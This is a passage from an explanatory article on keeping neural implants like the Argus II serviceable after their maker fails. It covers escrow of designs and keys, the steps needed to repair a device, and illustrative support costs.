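The pledge could pay for many security audits or several small research teams, but it is spread across many fields and equals only about 7% of Neuralink's 2025 funding round. Its value also depends on the price of ether. Buterin accepts that making a system verifiable by others adds costs, but he considers this worthwhile where security matters most. A pledge from one person can start such projects, but patients would need to know who will take them over when the money is spent.

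### Keeping one implant running after its maker fails

Escrow is meant for cases where a maker goes out of business. The maker deposits its designs, software and keys with an independent party, which releases them if certain events occur. Businesses already use escrow for software they can't do without.

The Argus II shows what a deposit would have to contain. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* describes how its parts were connected. The belt processor sent instructions by wire to a radio coil in the glasses, and the coil passed both power and data to the implant. Suppose that a user's belt processor fails five years after the maker has closed. To restore the user's sight, a clinic would have to

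1. find the fault, using the maker's service manuals and diagnostic software. If the implanted part has failed, only surgery can help;
2. get a licence to use the designs, and the regulator's permission for somebody to take responsibility for the repaired device;
3. obtain a spare processor, or build one from circuit diagrams, a list of suppliers and the maker's test equipment. If a supplier no longer makes a chip, an engineer has to redesign the circuit;
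4. install the software, which takes the source code, the exact tools that the maker used to build it, and a signing key if the processor accepts only signed programs;
5. connect the processor to the implant, using the radio protocol and any secret key stored in that implant;
6. restore the user's own settings and check that each of the 60 electrodes delivers a safe current;
7. see the user regularly, and report any faults to the regulator.

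Publishing the designs would help with the third and fourth steps and parts of the first and fifth. It wouldn't provide the patient's settings or the keys, which have to stay secret even in a fully open system, so an open implant still needs escrow for both.

The clinic would also need people who understand the device. *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, a consensus study, lists specialist care, technical expertise, access to advanced hospitals and substantial funding among the requirements for continued support. An escrow agent can't store expertise, but the maker could test whether the deposited files are complete by having an outside team rebuild the processor from them before the first patient has surgery.

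An agreement to release a device's designs only if its maker went bankrupt would not have helped Second Sight's users, because the company cut off support without going through bankruptcy. A better condition would be the maker's failure to repair a device within, say, 60 days. US bankruptcy law lets existing licensees keep using the designs after the maker goes bankrupt, so clinics should get their licences when they start implanting the device.

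Holding the signing keys is dangerous because anyone who steals them might be able to send commands to every implant. The maker could split a key among five institutions so that any three together could use it, but no fewer. A thief would have to break into three institutions, and the clinic could still get help if two had closed.

#### What the repair service would cost

Suppose that engineers, test equipment and dealing with regulators cost $800,000 a year regardless of the number of users, and that parts and clinic visits cost another $3,000 per user. These figures are invented, but they show why one clinic can't do the work alone.

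| Number of users | Yearly cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | $803,000 |
| 350 | about $5,300 |
| 1,750 | about $3,500 |
| 20,000 | about $3,000 |

One shared service centre for the 350 Argus II users would have cost $1.85 million a year, or $37 million over 20 years. That is more than Second Sight ever earned from the device, but only about an eighth of what its backers spent. Including support in the price of each implant would have added about $106,000 for 20 years, or about $37,000 for seven.

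Some devices would never reach patients if their makers had to pay for long-term support in advance, and a regulator that demanded 20 years of support should expect fewer implants for rare conditions. Open standards could reduce the cost. If five makers with 350 users each agreed on the same outer processor and radio protocol, one centre could look after all 1,750 people with one stock of spare parts. The yearly cost per user would fall by about a third, and the centre could continue if any one of the companies closed.
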